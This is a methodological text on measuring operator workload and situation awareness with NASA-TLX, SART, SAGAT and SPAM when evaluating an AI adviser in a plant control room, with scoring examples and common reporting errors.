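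Babaei and colleagues' .23 is compatible with Rubio and colleagues' .98 because Babaei and colleagues compared individuals' scores on one task, whereas Rubio and colleagues compared group averages across eight tasks. A questionnaire can correctly rank tasks by a group's average workload and still be a poor guide to which of two operators had the higher workload.

Rubio and colleagues found that NASA-TLX scores correlated at .75 with response time and .65 with tracking error, and recommended the questionnaire for predicting how an individual will perform. But their correlations appear to pool all the conditions, and harder conditions produce both worse performance and higher ratings, so the correlations may partly reflect differences between conditions rather than between people. Within a single task, Babaei and colleagues found a correlation of only −.23 between workload and typing speed.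 That is too weak for a plant to use someone's workload score to predict how well they will handle a fault.

### Whether the ratings can be averaged

Averaging ratings makes sense only on an interval scale, where equal steps mean equal amounts of whatever people are rating. On an ordinal scale, 60 is more than 40 and 40 is more than 20, but the two gaps may differ in size.

In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) tested which kind of scale the six ratings form. They found that researchers can usually treat each rating as interval data when analysing groups, but only as ordinal data when analysing individuals. They concluded that both the weighted and raw scores are mathematically meaningless, and recommended analysing the six ratings separately.

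The spacing can change a result. Suppose an adviser lowers an operator's Mental Demand rating but raises their Frustration rating, and the other four ratings stay the same. In the "respaced" rows, all four marks stay in the same order, but steps in the lower half of the scale count as bigger changes than they appear to be.

| | Without adviser | With adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mental Demand, as marked | 80 | 60 |
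| Frustration, as marked | 20 | 35 |
| Average of the two, as marked | 50 | 47.5 |
| Mental Demand, respaced | 80 | 65 |
| Frustration, respaced | 20 | 45 |
| Average of the two, respaced | 50 | 55 |

The adviser seems to lower workload with one spacing and raise it with the other. If the ratings are only ordinal, the data can't show which spacing is right. Babaei and colleagues also cite Estes, who found that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload increases, so the same change in workload moves the rating by different amounts in different parts of the scale.

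This problem does not arise when all the ratings that change move in the same direction. If an operator rates some items lower with the adviser and none higher, the average falls however the scale is spaced. The average is therefore least trustworthy when some ratings rise and others fall, and a researcher should then look at the separate ratings anyway.

Hart and Staveland also offered a more general defence of their scores. They wrote that the numbers "may not have provided even interval data", but kept them because they changed reliably when the tasks did. Joost de Winter develops a similar idea in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (2014). He argues that a workload score is the product of a procedure, not a measurement of something that exists independently, as mass does. Researchers should therefore judge the score by how well it predicts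 things they care about.

On this view, averaging is acceptable if the average is useful. That depends on whether the average predicts other measures, and its −.23 correlation with typing speed is weak evidence that it does. The case is stronger for comparing versions of a task, where the average has often changed as expected. A sensible compromise is to treat the average as a rough index and not draw conclusions from it when the six ratings diverge.

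### Different workload behind the same score

Two operators can have the same overall NASA-TLX score of 50 even though one was rushed and the other was frustrated by confusing messages, so the overall score doesn't show which problem a designer should fix.

Looking at the six ratings separately often helps, but they are less specific than their names suggest. Rubio and colleagues tested whether the pattern of ratings could identify which task a student had done. The NASA-TLX pattern distinguished single tasks from combined ones, but not memory tasks from steering tasks. SWAT and the Workload Profile made both distinctions. Babaei and colleagues also doubt that the ratings give designers enough to act on, since a high frustration rating does not show which part of a system to change. A researcher can investigate this by asking operators what frustrated them or by checking which messages they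 were reading at the time.

Hart and Staveland knew that the scales overlap but did not consider it much of a problem in practice. They thought people's responses to a task depend on its demands but can also add information. For example, ratings of demand alone would miss people who cope by dropping tasks or lowering their standards.

Hart and Staveland added importance weights so that the total would reflect the main source of load in each task, but the 15 pairwise comparisons that set the weights only rank the items. Babaei and colleagues cite a 1991 analysis by Nygren, who attributed the smaller differences between people to averaging several ratings rather than to weighting them. Researchers can avoid the ranking problem by using the raw score or a weighting method that allows ties, but they still can't determine from either score what caused the load.

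### Memory, context and contrast

Ratings given after a task depend on memory, and it is unclear which aspect of a changing workload they reflect. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework by Xie and Salvendy that separates peak workload, average workload and accumulated workload (the total over the task). Xie and Salvendy argue that all three influence ratings, but nobody knows by how much.

An AI adviser that takes over routine monitoring but requires close attention during a fault could lower the average workload and raise the peak, and a single NASA-TLX rating for the shift might not change. Rating short segments reduces this problem but can't remove it, because workload can peak even within a five-minute episode.

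Ratings also respond to what people learn about their own performance. In *Dissociations among measures of mental workload*, a Purdue University dissertation, participants received feedback on how far they were from a goal. They rated their workload higher when the feedback showed them further from the goal, but their performance and heart rate did not follow the same pattern. An adviser that points out every mistake might also raise workload scores.

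Such a rise is not necessarily an error, because feeling inadequate may be part of the burden of a task. The dissertation also found that the feedback affected only the ratings related to the person, while those related to the task matched the performance results. This is another reason to look at the ratings separately.

The scores can also depend on contrast with earlier scenarios, but Babaei and colleagues' experiment showed little sign of this. Participants did an easy memory task before one round of typing and a hard one before the other. They rated only the typing, and the raw TLX averaged 49.9 after the easy memory task and 50.6 after the hard one. This comparison was within-subjects, so it was a better test than the comparison of typing speeds. But memorising and typing are quite different, and people may find it harder to rate two versions of the same alarm scenario independently.

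Many of these effects add noise rather than making ratings useless, as the retest correlation of .83 suggests.

### Why so many studies use it

If the NASA-TLX has these problems, its popularity needs explaining. De Winter counted how often publications mentioned 22 workload questionnaires over time. Mentions of the NASA-TLX grew very rapidly, while those of SWAT and the Cooper-Harper scale grew modestly. Many other questionnaires soon fell out of use.

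De Winter attributes this to the Matthew effect, in which things attract more users because they are already popular. Researchers pick the NASA-TLX because reviewers know it and earlier studies used it, and each new study adds to that precedent. De Winter found no sign that researchers had steadily improved the questionnaire. For example, Babaei and colleagues found two versions on NASA's website with different labels at the ends of the scales.

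Babaei and colleagues identified 270 papers published at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, between 2011 and 2020 that measured mental workload. All but two used the NASA-TLX.

The Matthew effect doesn't imply that the questionnaire is bad. Hill and colleagues' comparison gave researchers an early reason to choose it, and its wide use makes comparable studies easier to find. But most of the thousands of studies that cite it used it to evaluate something else, so the citation count overstates how often its validity has been tested.

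Switching to another questionnaire would not solve everything either. De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), replying to de Winter in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, compare mental work with lifting. One can measure the force needed to lift an object, but how hard the lift is depends on the person's fitness and training. They argue that researchers need other measures alongside self-reports. These other measures often disagree with ratings, which led Matthews, De Winter and Hancock to question, in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, whether they all reflect a single thing called workload.

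### Which claims a score supports

The strongest use of the NASA-TLX is to compare similar tasks done by the same people. Here is how it applies to some claims that a study of the control room adviser might make:

| Claim | Does a NASA-TLX score support it? |
|---|---|
| Operators found similar faults less demanding with the adviser. | Yes, if the same operators worked in both conditions, in varied order, and rated the same work on the same form. |
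| The adviser reduced time pressure but increased frustration. | Yes, if those two ratings changed consistently across operators. |
| Operators with the adviser had attention to spare for a second fault. | No. The researcher has to give them a second task. |
| Operators were not overloaded. | No. There is no general cut-off for overload. |
| Running the plant is more demanding than nursing. | No. The ratings don't share a common reference point. |
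| The adviser cut workload by a quarter, from 60 to 45. | No. It cut the score by 15 points. |
| The adviser had no effect on workload. | Not just because the difference was not significant. The study may have been too small or the scale too insensitive. |

A low NASA-TLX score doesn't show how much spare attention an operator has for extra work, because that depends on what the work involves. Multiple Resource Theory, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, holds that tasks interfere more when they need the same mental resources. An operator who is busy reading alarms may be able to listen to a colleague but not read a second screen. The NASA-TLX has one rating for all mental demand, so it can't show which of these tasks the operator could add.

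It is also hard to tell from a NASA-TLX score whether an operator is overloaded, because people can keep up their performance by trying harder or lower their workload by doing the job less thoroughly. A score of 45 could come from an operator who is coping well or from one who has stopped checking half the alarms. Babaei and colleagues mention two groups from Grier's collection of published scores who did nothing but wait and still averaged 12.0 and 14.8. Zero on the form therefore does not seem to correspond to doing nothing, which makes percentages misleading.

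Hart and Staveland concluded that overall workload ratings cannot be compared between tasks, because they may reflect time pressure in one and difficult decisions in another. In their data, tracking a target while doing a memory task got higher workload ratings than flying an aircraft simulator, the opposite of what workload researchers would expect. The people in the simulator were qualified pilots doing familiar work, and they probably compared it with other flights rather than with laboratory tasks.

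Workload ratings may not be comparable even within a single control room, because an AI adviser can change the operators' job. Operators who used to diagnose faults may now mostly check diagnoses. Babaei and colleagues cite research by Howard and colleagues, who found that people respond differently to an added task than to a harder version of the same task, and who considered the workload ratings from the two not comparable. A researcher can still report that operators found handling the fault less demanding overall, but should be cautious about attributing the difference to any particular part of the job.

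### Signs of misuse in a paper

Babaei and colleagues examined 75 of the CHI papers, chosen at random, in detail. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but it gives a good idea of what to look for.

Fourteen papers changed the number of points on the scales, and five added items such as annoyance or satisfaction. Changing the number of points is usually a minor issue if the scores are converted correctly. Adding items is more serious if they count toward the total, because the total then measures something else. Satisfaction is a particularly bad item to add in a study of an AI adviser, since people could like the adviser without finding the work easier.

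Two papers used only the Mental Demand rating. This is reasonable if they report the result as mental demand, but a single rating is not a NASA-TLX score.

Only 14 papers stated that they used the raw score and two that they used the weighted one, so readers of the others have to guess. Only five said whether participants answered on paper or on a screen. *Design Matters* (2025) warns that differences in the visual design of the scales may also bias results. Without these details, readers can't safely compare the scores with those from another study. A paper should also state which end of the Performance scale was high.

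If a paper gives only the total NASA-TLX score and not the six ratings behind it, readers can't tell which ratings changed or whether the averaging problem affects the result. A table with the average and spread of each rating in each condition takes up little space.

Twenty papers compared the separate NASA-TLX ratings without calculating a total. Babaei and colleagues count this as a problem because the ratings were meant to be combined, but *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* recommends it. Comparing them separately is defensible if the researchers planned to do so and report all six results. But six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. The ratings are correlated, so the real chance is probably lower, but a paper that highlights one significant rating out of six still needs a good reason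 for choosing that one.

Some papers use NASA-TLX scores to draw conclusions about concepts other than workload. The sampled papers used 22 terms for what the NASA-TLX measured, including "task difficulty" and "cognitive load". Cognitive load is a concept from research on learning and has its own questionnaires. Other papers used the score as a sign of usability without explaining the connection. A paper that reports lower NASA-TLX scores and concludes that an adviser is easier to use, safer or better for learning needs separate evidence for that conclusion.

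## Giving and scoring SART

With SART, people rate ten aspects of a situation and of their own attention, usually from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The researcher adds up the ratings in three groups (demand on attention, supply of attention, and understanding) and combines the three sums into one score. This is quick, but the score can rise while the person's understanding stays the same or gets worse.

### Where the items came from

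R. M. Taylor, of the Royal Air Force (RAF) Institute of Aviation Medicine, suspected that "situational awareness" had started as aircrew jargon, and set out to learn what aircrew meant by it before asking them to rate it. Taylor's paper in the AGARD proceedings describes interviews with 84 RAF aircrew, in several stages:

1. Test aircrew described flights with high or low situation awareness. Taylor cut their 43 descriptions to 29, including landing at an unfamiliar airfield in poor weather and cruising on autopilot.
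2. Fifteen other test aircrew compared these flights three at a time. Each time, they named something important for awareness that two of the flights had and the third lacked, and then rated all 29 flights on it. This produced 44 characteristics.
3. Taylor reduced the 44 to ten, based on how often aircrew had named them and how closely the ratings were related.
4. Ten more test aircrew rated the flights on the ten characteristics. Taylor then sorted these into demand, supply and understanding, guided by the ratings and by theories of attention.
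5. To check the grouping, 43 pilots and navigators of Tornado combat aircraft rated twelve tactical decisions, such as whether to fly around bad weather.

The comparisons in the second stage follow the repertory grid method, which draws out the distinctions people make without giving them a list to choose from. The items therefore reflect how aircrew think, which helps when aircrew fill in the questionnaire. Plant operators might not have named the same ten.

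The three groups also simplify the data. The Tornado crews' ratings formed four clusters, and familiarity clustered with division of attention and spare capacity rather than with the two information items, although it still correlated with the crews' direct ratings of understanding. All the participants rated imagined situations. Taylor wrote that SART still needed trials on real tasks, clearer wording and a standard briefing.

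### The ten items

| Part | Item | What a high rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Instability | The situation was likely to change suddenly. |
| Demand | Variability | Many factors were changing. |
| Demand | Complexity | The situation was complicated, with many connected parts. |
| Supply | Arousal | The person was alert and ready to act. |
| Supply | Concentration | The person brought their thoughts to bear on the situation. |
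| Supply | Division of attention | The person spread their attention widely. |
| Supply | Spare capacity | The person had mental capacity left for anything new. |
| Understanding | Information quantity | The person received and understood a lot of information. |
| Understanding | Information quality | The information was good and useful. |
| Understanding | Familiarity | The person had a lot of relevant experience or knowledge. |

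Participants need some training on what the items mean, because several sound alike. In the pump failure, forty alarms in a minute would be a reason for a high variability rating. The complexity rating depends more on how the faults affect one another, and the instability rating on whether the reactor temperature could suddenly jump. A researcher can go through one practice scenario item by item and ask participants to explain their ratings.

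Even trained people may not distinguish all ten items. Among the Tornado pilots, ratings of complexity and variability correlated at .87. Taylor thought that complexity, variability and instability looked redundant, as did arousal and concentration, and information quantity and quality. But the longer list was kept because the items might vary separately in other tasks. For example, an adviser that groups related alarms could make a fault seem less complex while the plant remains just as unstable.

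The supply items can also offset each other. A person who concentrates harder usually has less spare capacity, and among the pilots concentration and spare capacity correlated at −.38. An operator who goes from relaxed to fully absorbed may therefore have much the same supply total as before.

The name of the "division of attention" scale varies. *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, lists "focussing of attention" instead. An operator who stares at a single alarm would rate focusing high and division low, so the form has to say what each end of the scale means.

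### Short and long forms

Taylor proposed three-item and ten-item forms of SART. On the three-item form, participants rate demand, supply and understanding directly. This form suits simulations and flight trials in which the researcher wants ratings during the task but can't interrupt it for long. Participants can mark a seven-point scale or say "low", "medium" or "high", which the researcher records as 1, 2 or 3.

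The ten-item form takes longer but gives more detail about what changed, so it is better for ratings after a task. The guide *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)* also describes a 14-rating version, which adds the three direct ratings and one rating of overall awareness to the ten items. The four extra ratings are useful for comparison but don't belong in the ten-item score.

For the control room adviser, the ten-item form after each scenario is the sensible default. The short form makes sense if the researcher wants separate ratings of the operator's situation awareness before the pump failure, during the diagnosis, and after the repair.

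### When to ask

Most studies give SART after the task. In *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had nuclear reactor operators fill in SART and the NASA-TLX after each simulated startup, shutdown or accident. In *Experiment data*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) collected ratings during breaks of about ten minutes between control room scenarios, which lasted 15 to 18 minutes each.

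As with the NASA-TLX, the instructions should say which period to rate, and one set of ratings then has to cover all of it.

Pausing the simulation avoids this, and short pauses may do little harm. In the same AGARD proceedings, Endsley reports stopping simulated air battles up to three times, for up to two minutes each time, without a significant effect on how well the pilots fought. She was cautious about this result and advised checking it by running some trials without stops. An operator who can see the screens during a pause can keep diagnosing the fault, so the researcher should hide the screens or at least handle them the same way in every condition.

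Participants should give their ratings before anyone tells them how they did. *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)* warns that people's impressions of their own performance may influence such ratings, and praise or criticism from the researcher would make this worse. If participants fill in both SART and the NASA-TLX, the order should be the same in every condition, since answering one may affect the other.

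### What "information quality" covers

When the questionnaire was new, the information came from instruments, displays, the radio and the view outside. An operator with an AI adviser also gets a diagnosis and a recommendation. One operator might rate the quality of the plant's readings, another the adviser's message, and a third a mixture of both. *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)* points out that the answers don't show which information a person had in mind.

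It seems best to include everything the operator used, because that is what their understanding was based on. It also keeps the question the same in both conditions. The researcher could say:

> For information quality, rate all the information you used to understand the plant, including alarms, readings and anything the adviser told you. For information quantity, rate only what you took in and understood, not everything that was on the screen.

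Researchers can then use a separate question about the adviser's information, which doesn't count toward the score, to see whether people liked or disliked the adviser itself.

The information quality rating does not measure accuracy. An operator who receives a clear, confident but wrong diagnosis may rate information quality 7 because nothing on the screen suggested an error. The researcher knows whether the advice was right in each scenario and should report the ratings for right and wrong advice separately. If operators rate the information equally highly in both cases, they probably did not notice the errors.

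Familiarity causes a different problem because it depends on prior experience, which an adviser does not change within a single session. An operator who gets a second pump failure an hour after the first will find it more familiar. If their familiarity rating rises from 3 to 6, their SART score goes up by three points whether or not the adviser helped. Varying the order of the conditions reduces this problem, but researchers should also look at the familiarity item separately.

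### The formula

The usual formula is:

SA = U − (D − S)

U, D and S are the sums of the understanding, demand and supply ratings. D − S is the amount by which the demand on attention exceeds the supply. Someone short of attention will presumably miss things, so the formula subtracts the shortfall from their understanding. If they have more attention than the situation demands, D − S is negative and the formula adds the surplus. U + S − D is equivalent and easier to calculate.

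Taylor's 1990 paper does not contain this formula. For researchers who wanted a single score, Taylor suggested deriving one from people's comparisons of the three parts, which would have shown how much each part mattered to them. The formula instead gives a point of surplus attention the same weight as a point of understanding.

The Tornado data give little reason to do that. The pilots' ratings of overall awareness correlated with understanding (.42) but had almost no relation to demand (.04) or supply (.08). The navigators' ratings correlated with all three.

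With ten items rated from 1 to 7, demand and understanding can each run from 3 to 21, and supply from 4 to 28. The limits of the score are therefore:

- Lowest: 3 − (21 − 4) = −14
- Highest: 21 − (3 − 28) = 46

A person who marks the middle of every scale scores 12 − (12 − 16) = 16. As with the NASA-TLX, percentage changes in the score are misleading.

The formula adds seven ratings and subtracts only three, so people who tend to give high numbers get higher scores. Marking 5 for everything gives 20, and marking 3 for everything gives 12. Here too, it is safer to compare each person's ratings with their own other ratings than with someone else's.

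### A worked example

Suppose the operator handles the pump failure without the adviser and rates it, then handles a matching fault with the adviser. The adviser sorts the alarms, and the operator now rates each demand item 3. The last column shows what would happen if the operator also understood less because they followed the recommendation without studying the plant.

| | Without adviser | With adviser, same understanding | With adviser, less understanding |
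|---|---|---|---|
| Demand (instability, variability, complexity) | 5 + 4 + 6 = 15 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| Supply (arousal, concentration, division, spare capacity) | 5 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 19 | 5 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 19 | 5 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 19 |
| Understanding (quantity, quality, familiarity) | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 |
| SART score | 12 − (15 − 19) = 16 | 12 − (9 − 19) = 22 | 9 − (9 − 19) = 19 |

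The score rises by six points in the middle column, although the operator understands the plant no better than before, and by three points in the last column, although every understanding rating has dropped. A researcher who reported only the totals could claim in both cases that the adviser improved situation awareness.

An operator with less to attend to may be in a better position to understand what happens next, and one could defend the higher score on that basis. This is a reason to expect better understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding improved, because the operator could also use the freed attention to think about something unrelated to the task.

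A score of 22 could also come from an adviser that left demand at 15 and raised understanding from 12 to 18, which would be a much better result. Researchers therefore have to report demand, supply and understanding separately, with the average and spread of each in every condition. Researchers studying whether an adviser keeps people informed should choose understanding as the main SART result before seeing the data. Demand ratings are closer to a measure of workload.

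Salmon and colleagues report the three parts along with the total. Twenty students did a military planning task and averaged 13.9 for demand, 20.15 for supply and 13.5 for understanding, for a total of 19.75. Readers can see that supply contributed more to the total than understanding did. They can also check the total, since it should equal average understanding plus average supply minus average demand, as long as all the averages cover the same people.

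### Errors to look for in papers

The first thing to check is the arithmetic. Here are the results of some wrong calculations for the first two columns of the example:

| Calculation | Without adviser | With adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: U − (D − S) | 16 | 22 |
| Demand and supply swapped: U − (S − D) | 8 | 2 |
| Brackets left out: U − D − S | −22 | −16 |
| Average of all ten ratings | 4.6 | 4.0 |

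Swapping demand and supply turns the adviser's apparent benefit into a loss. Leaving out the brackets gives the right change here only because supply stayed the same. Any rise in supply would have counted against the adviser, and a rise of more than six points would have lowered the score. Missing brackets are often easy to spot, since −22 is below the lowest possible score. Averaging all ten ratings treats a complicated, unstable situation as a sign of good awareness, so the average falls when the adviser makes the work less demanding.

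Readers can't run these checks if a paper leaves out the formula. Amazu and colleagues list all ten items and the 1 to 7 scale in their data description, but not how they calculated their "SART Index". A different formula was published for one study of an AI adviser, which a later section works through. Xiao and colleagues state which formula they used, that items 1 to 3 are demand, 4 to 7 supply and 8 to 10 understanding, and that they summed the ratings in each group.

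A paper should also print the items as participants saw them. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the researchers used division or focusing of attention, or whether they dropped an item that seemed irrelevant, which would change the range of the score.

Totals from different versions of SART are not comparable. Scores on the three-item form with seven-point scales run from −5 to 13, so the highest possible score is lower than the 16 that a person gets on the ten-item form by marking the middle of every scale. Some researchers may also average the ratings within each part before applying the formula. With the same answers, the operator's score would then be 4 − (5 − 4.75) = 3.75 instead of 16.

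The length of the rating scale also affects the range of scores. Ten items rated from 1 to 5 give scores from −8 to 32. To compare these ratings with seven-point ones, a researcher can subtract 1 from each rating, multiply by 1.5 and add 1 before calculating the score. This lines up the ends of the scales, though people may still use five points differently from seven.

Missing answers can distort a score as much as a wrong formula. If the operator in the example skips complexity, which they would have rated 6, and the spreadsheet counts the blank as zero, the score rises from 16 to 22. That error is as large as the adviser's whole effect. Amazu and colleagues note that participants left some of their survey data incomplete. An on-screen form can require an answer to every item, and the researcher should check a paper form before the participant leaves.

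SART's dimensions (demand, supply and understanding) don't correspond to Endsley's levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection). Some papers still treat SART as a measure of those levels, and Amazu and colleagues describe their SART data as giving insight into all three. None of the ten items is about what the operator expects to happen next, so a researcher who wants to know whether the operator foresaw the automatic shutdown has to ask directly.

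## What a SART score can and cannot show

A SART score combines how well people feel they understood a situation with how demanding they found it and how much attention they had for it. It is weak evidence of what they knew, because people cannot report what they failed to notice. An operator who missed a drop in cooling flow may rate their understanding as highly as a colleague who saw it and worked out the cause, if everything else on the screens seemed to make sense.

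*Revisiting the Brief Nuclear Usability Measure* (Kovesdi, 2024), a study of licensed nuclear operators, suggests that SART may reflect people's confidence. Confidence also depends on how things turned out. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that people who succeed at a task may rate their awareness too high, and people who do badly may rate it too low.

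An AI adviser could widen the gap between a person's confidence and their knowledge, because a clear diagnosis makes a confusing set of alarms feel explained even when the diagnosis is wrong.

To find out what people knew, researchers have to ask them factual questions about the situation. The two best-known methods are SAGAT, which pauses the task for the questions, and SPAM, which lets the task continue.

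### SAGAT

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is the objective method that Endsley presented at the 1989 symposium where Taylor introduced SART. In a study of the control room adviser, it would work like this:

1. The researcher works out what an operator needs to know at each stage of the job, usually with the help of experts, and writes questions that have one correct answer.
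2. Operators practise in a few trials that include freezes.
3. At a moment the operator can't predict, the researcher freezes the simulation and blanks every screen, including the adviser's.
4. The operator answers a set of questions about the plant as it was at that moment.
5. The screens come back and the scenario continues.
6. The researcher marks the answers against the simulator's records or an expert's answers.

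Moens and colleagues recommend three to five training trials, about 10 to 15 questions per freeze, and freezes of no more than two minutes. The first freeze should come at least three minutes into the scenario, and later ones should be three to six minutes apart. A 15-minute scenario therefore has room for about three freezes. The operator has only about six minutes between the pump failure and the automatic shutdown, so probably only one or two freezes would fall within the emergency.

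The questions should cover all three of Endsley's levels. For example:

| Level | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the flow in the main cooling line doing? | Rising, falling, steady |
| Comprehension | Which of these readings does the adviser's diagnosis fail to explain? | Pump current, reactor temperature, tank level, none of them |
| Projection | If nobody acts, which limit will the plant reach first? | Temperature, pressure, tank level |

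The comprehension question in the table requires the operator to have compared the adviser's diagnosis with the plant. "What has failed?" would be a worse question, because an operator could answer it by repeating the diagnosis. The table's question works best if the adviser is right in some scenarios and wrong in others, so that "none of them" is not always the correct answer.

*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* lists some requirements for SAGAT questions. They should be clear, cover only what is relevant to the operator's awareness, and have answers that are easy to judge as right or wrong. On multiple-choice questions with three options, someone who knows nothing will get about a third right by guessing.

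Moens and colleagues advise against adding up scores across levels or freezes. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* reports perception and comprehension separately for drivers with an automated in-vehicle assistant. Happy participants got 70% of the perception questions right, compared with 86% to 88% for angry and neutral participants. The gap was wider for comprehension, where happy participants got 40% right and the others 65% to 68%. The assistant's reliability made almost no difference to either score. A combined score would not have shown that happy drivers had more trouble understanding the situation than perceiving it.

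Many studies adapt the procedure. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants in a flight simulator answered 38 questions on paper over six freezes, turning to their right so they could not see the displays. The researchers paused the simulation at predefined points after each part of the scenario, for up to five minutes, and added the correct answers into one score. Hiding the displays followed the usual advice, but the fixed stopping points may have let participants anticipate the questions, and the total doesn't show which level of awareness changed.

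### SPAM

Francis Durso and colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) in 1998 for air traffic controllers. The displays stay on and the work continues:

1. The researcher signals that a question is waiting, for example by ringing a telephone.
2. The operator answers when they are ready. The delay indicates their workload.
3. The researcher asks a short factual question, and the operator may look at the screens to answer it.
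4. The researcher records whether the answer is correct and, if it is, how long it took.

Salmon and colleagues give the example of asking a controller which of two aircraft is higher. A controller who already knows will answer at once, one who knows where to look will take slightly longer, and one who has lost track will have to search.

In the control room, the researcher might telephone an operator and ask, "Does the current in the main pump fit the adviser's diagnosis?" Suppose the operator takes nine seconds to pick up and another four to answer correctly. The slow pickup suggests that they were busy, and the quick reply suggests that they knew the answer or where to find it.

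SPAM takes into account that people don't need to memorise what they can look up. This becomes a weakness in studies with an AI adviser. If the adviser's screen displays the answer, a fast reply may show only that the operator read it there. The questions therefore have to be about something the operator should have checked for themselves.

The researcher should report the proportion of correct answers along with the response times. Otherwise, an operator who gets two of ten questions right, both quickly, would look better informed than one who takes longer and gets all ten right.

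### Problems with factual questions

SAGAT's freezes could disrupt a task, and SPAM's questions during the task could distract the operator. The evidence favours the freezes. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) found that SPAM had harmed performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that checked. None of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT found either effect. However, Moens and colleagues mention a construction study in which SPAM was less intrusive than SAGAT, and some people find the freezes annoying even when their performance doesn't suffer.

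Freezes may also change awareness itself. Once a researcher has asked about the standby pump, the operator may well look at it as soon as the screens come back. The questions can also prompt people to recall things they weren't thinking about. Moens and colleagues consider it unresolved whether SAGAT alters awareness in this way, since performance can be normal after a freeze even if the operator's attention has moved. Asking about many parts of the plant at each freeze at least avoids singling out the one that matters.

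With SPAM, operators can put off a question until they are less busy. The researcher then learns more about their awareness in quiet moments than in the busiest ones, when an adviser may matter most. Endsley also found correlations between SPAM scores and workload, so slow answers may come from a well-informed operator who is busy.

Good questions about situation awareness are hard to write because a fact that is vital at one moment can be irrelevant the next. *Situation Awareness and Workload Measures for SAFOR* (De Maio and Hart, 1999) discusses a study in which Endsley asked fighter pilots for their altitude. While circling on patrol, pilots had to hold a constant altitude and watched it closely. Once combat began, altitude mattered much less than gaining an advantage over the opponent. Some pilots recalled their altitude accurately, and others were wrong by more than 20,000 feet. Those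 errors don't necessarily mean the pilots had lost track of the fight.

An operator in a control room may know that the cooling flow is dropping dangerously without knowing the exact figure. Researchers can first test the questions on experienced operators and drop any that good operators get wrong with no effect on their work. A paper should also print its questions, since readers can't otherwise judge what a score of 80% means.

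Some papers confuse SAGAT and SPAM with self-ratings. For example, *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* lists both with SART as subjective methods. Choosing the questions for these tests takes judgement, but the operator's answers are right or wrong regardless of how the operator feels about them.

### How well SAGAT and SPAM work

Endsley's review covered 243 studies. SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness, such as one between two displays, in about 86% of the studies that tested for one, and in 94% of those that followed the recommended procedure and had enough participants. The figure for SPAM was 64%.

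These percentages probably overstate both methods' sensitivity, because researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds a difference. But a study that finds none may have compared two displays that were equally good. The SAGAT and SPAM studies also used different tasks, so the 86% and 64% figures are not directly comparable.

Endsley also concluded that SAGAT scores predict performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticised Endsley's synthesis for using statistical significance to select and score results. Small studies reach significance only when the effect in their sample happens to be large, so selecting significant results makes a relationship look stronger than it is.

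Moens and colleagues still call SAGAT the gold standard. They note that the evidence for its validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who created it, although those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. Evidence on SAGAT's reliability is limited and mixed. Researchers therefore have good reason to prefer SAGAT to SART for measuring what people know, but SAGAT is an imperfect measure of awareness, so disagreement between the two doesn't by itself prove that SART is wrong.

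### Comparisons of SART with factual tests

In 1998, Endsley, Selcon, Hardiman and Croft gave fighter pilots both SAGAT and SART and found no correlation between their scores on the two measures. SART scores rose with the pilots' confidence in their awareness and with their ratings of their own performance, as one would expect if they were rating how well things seemed to be going.

Salmon and colleagues describe two later comparisons. In one, air traffic controllers worked with a traditional display and an enhanced one. SAGAT scores differed between the displays, but SART scores and answers to questions asked during the task did not. Controllers with higher SAGAT scores for comprehension and projection tended to give lower SART ratings for understanding and supply, possibly because people who understand more of a situation are also more aware of what they don't know.

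In the other comparison, air defence teams handled an easy and a hard scenario. SART and both kinds of factual test distinguished the two scenarios. The two factual tests correlated with each other, but SART did not correlate significantly with either. SART scores can therefore change with the task without reflecting which people know more.

Salmon and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether the measures predict performance. Each of 20 students acted as a commander and used incoming reports to mark buildings, roads and dangers on a digital map. The researchers compared each finished map with an expert's, which had 25 markers. They also froze the task at random points and asked 24 questions in all. Afterwards the students filled in SART and answered interview questions about their decisions. The researchers compared what the students mentioned with an expert account.

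SAGAT scores correlated at .66 with the accuracy of the map, and scores on SAGAT's comprehension questions alone correlated at .69. Neither SART nor the interview correlated significantly with accuracy, and none of the three methods correlated significantly with another. Salmon and colleagues concluded that the methods measured different things.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the study was too small to settle it. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about .45 to be statistically significant. The correlations between SAGAT and SART, including their separate parts, ranged from −.23 to .38, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. The study also barely tested projection, because no student got more than one projection question right.

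The performance measure may also have favoured SAGAT, because many of SAGAT's questions were about the things students had to mark on the map. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the perception questions, which asked where things were and how many there were, were closest to the map task and did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

Correlation with performance is an imperfect test of an awareness measure, because an operator who understands the situation may still lack the skill or time to act. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

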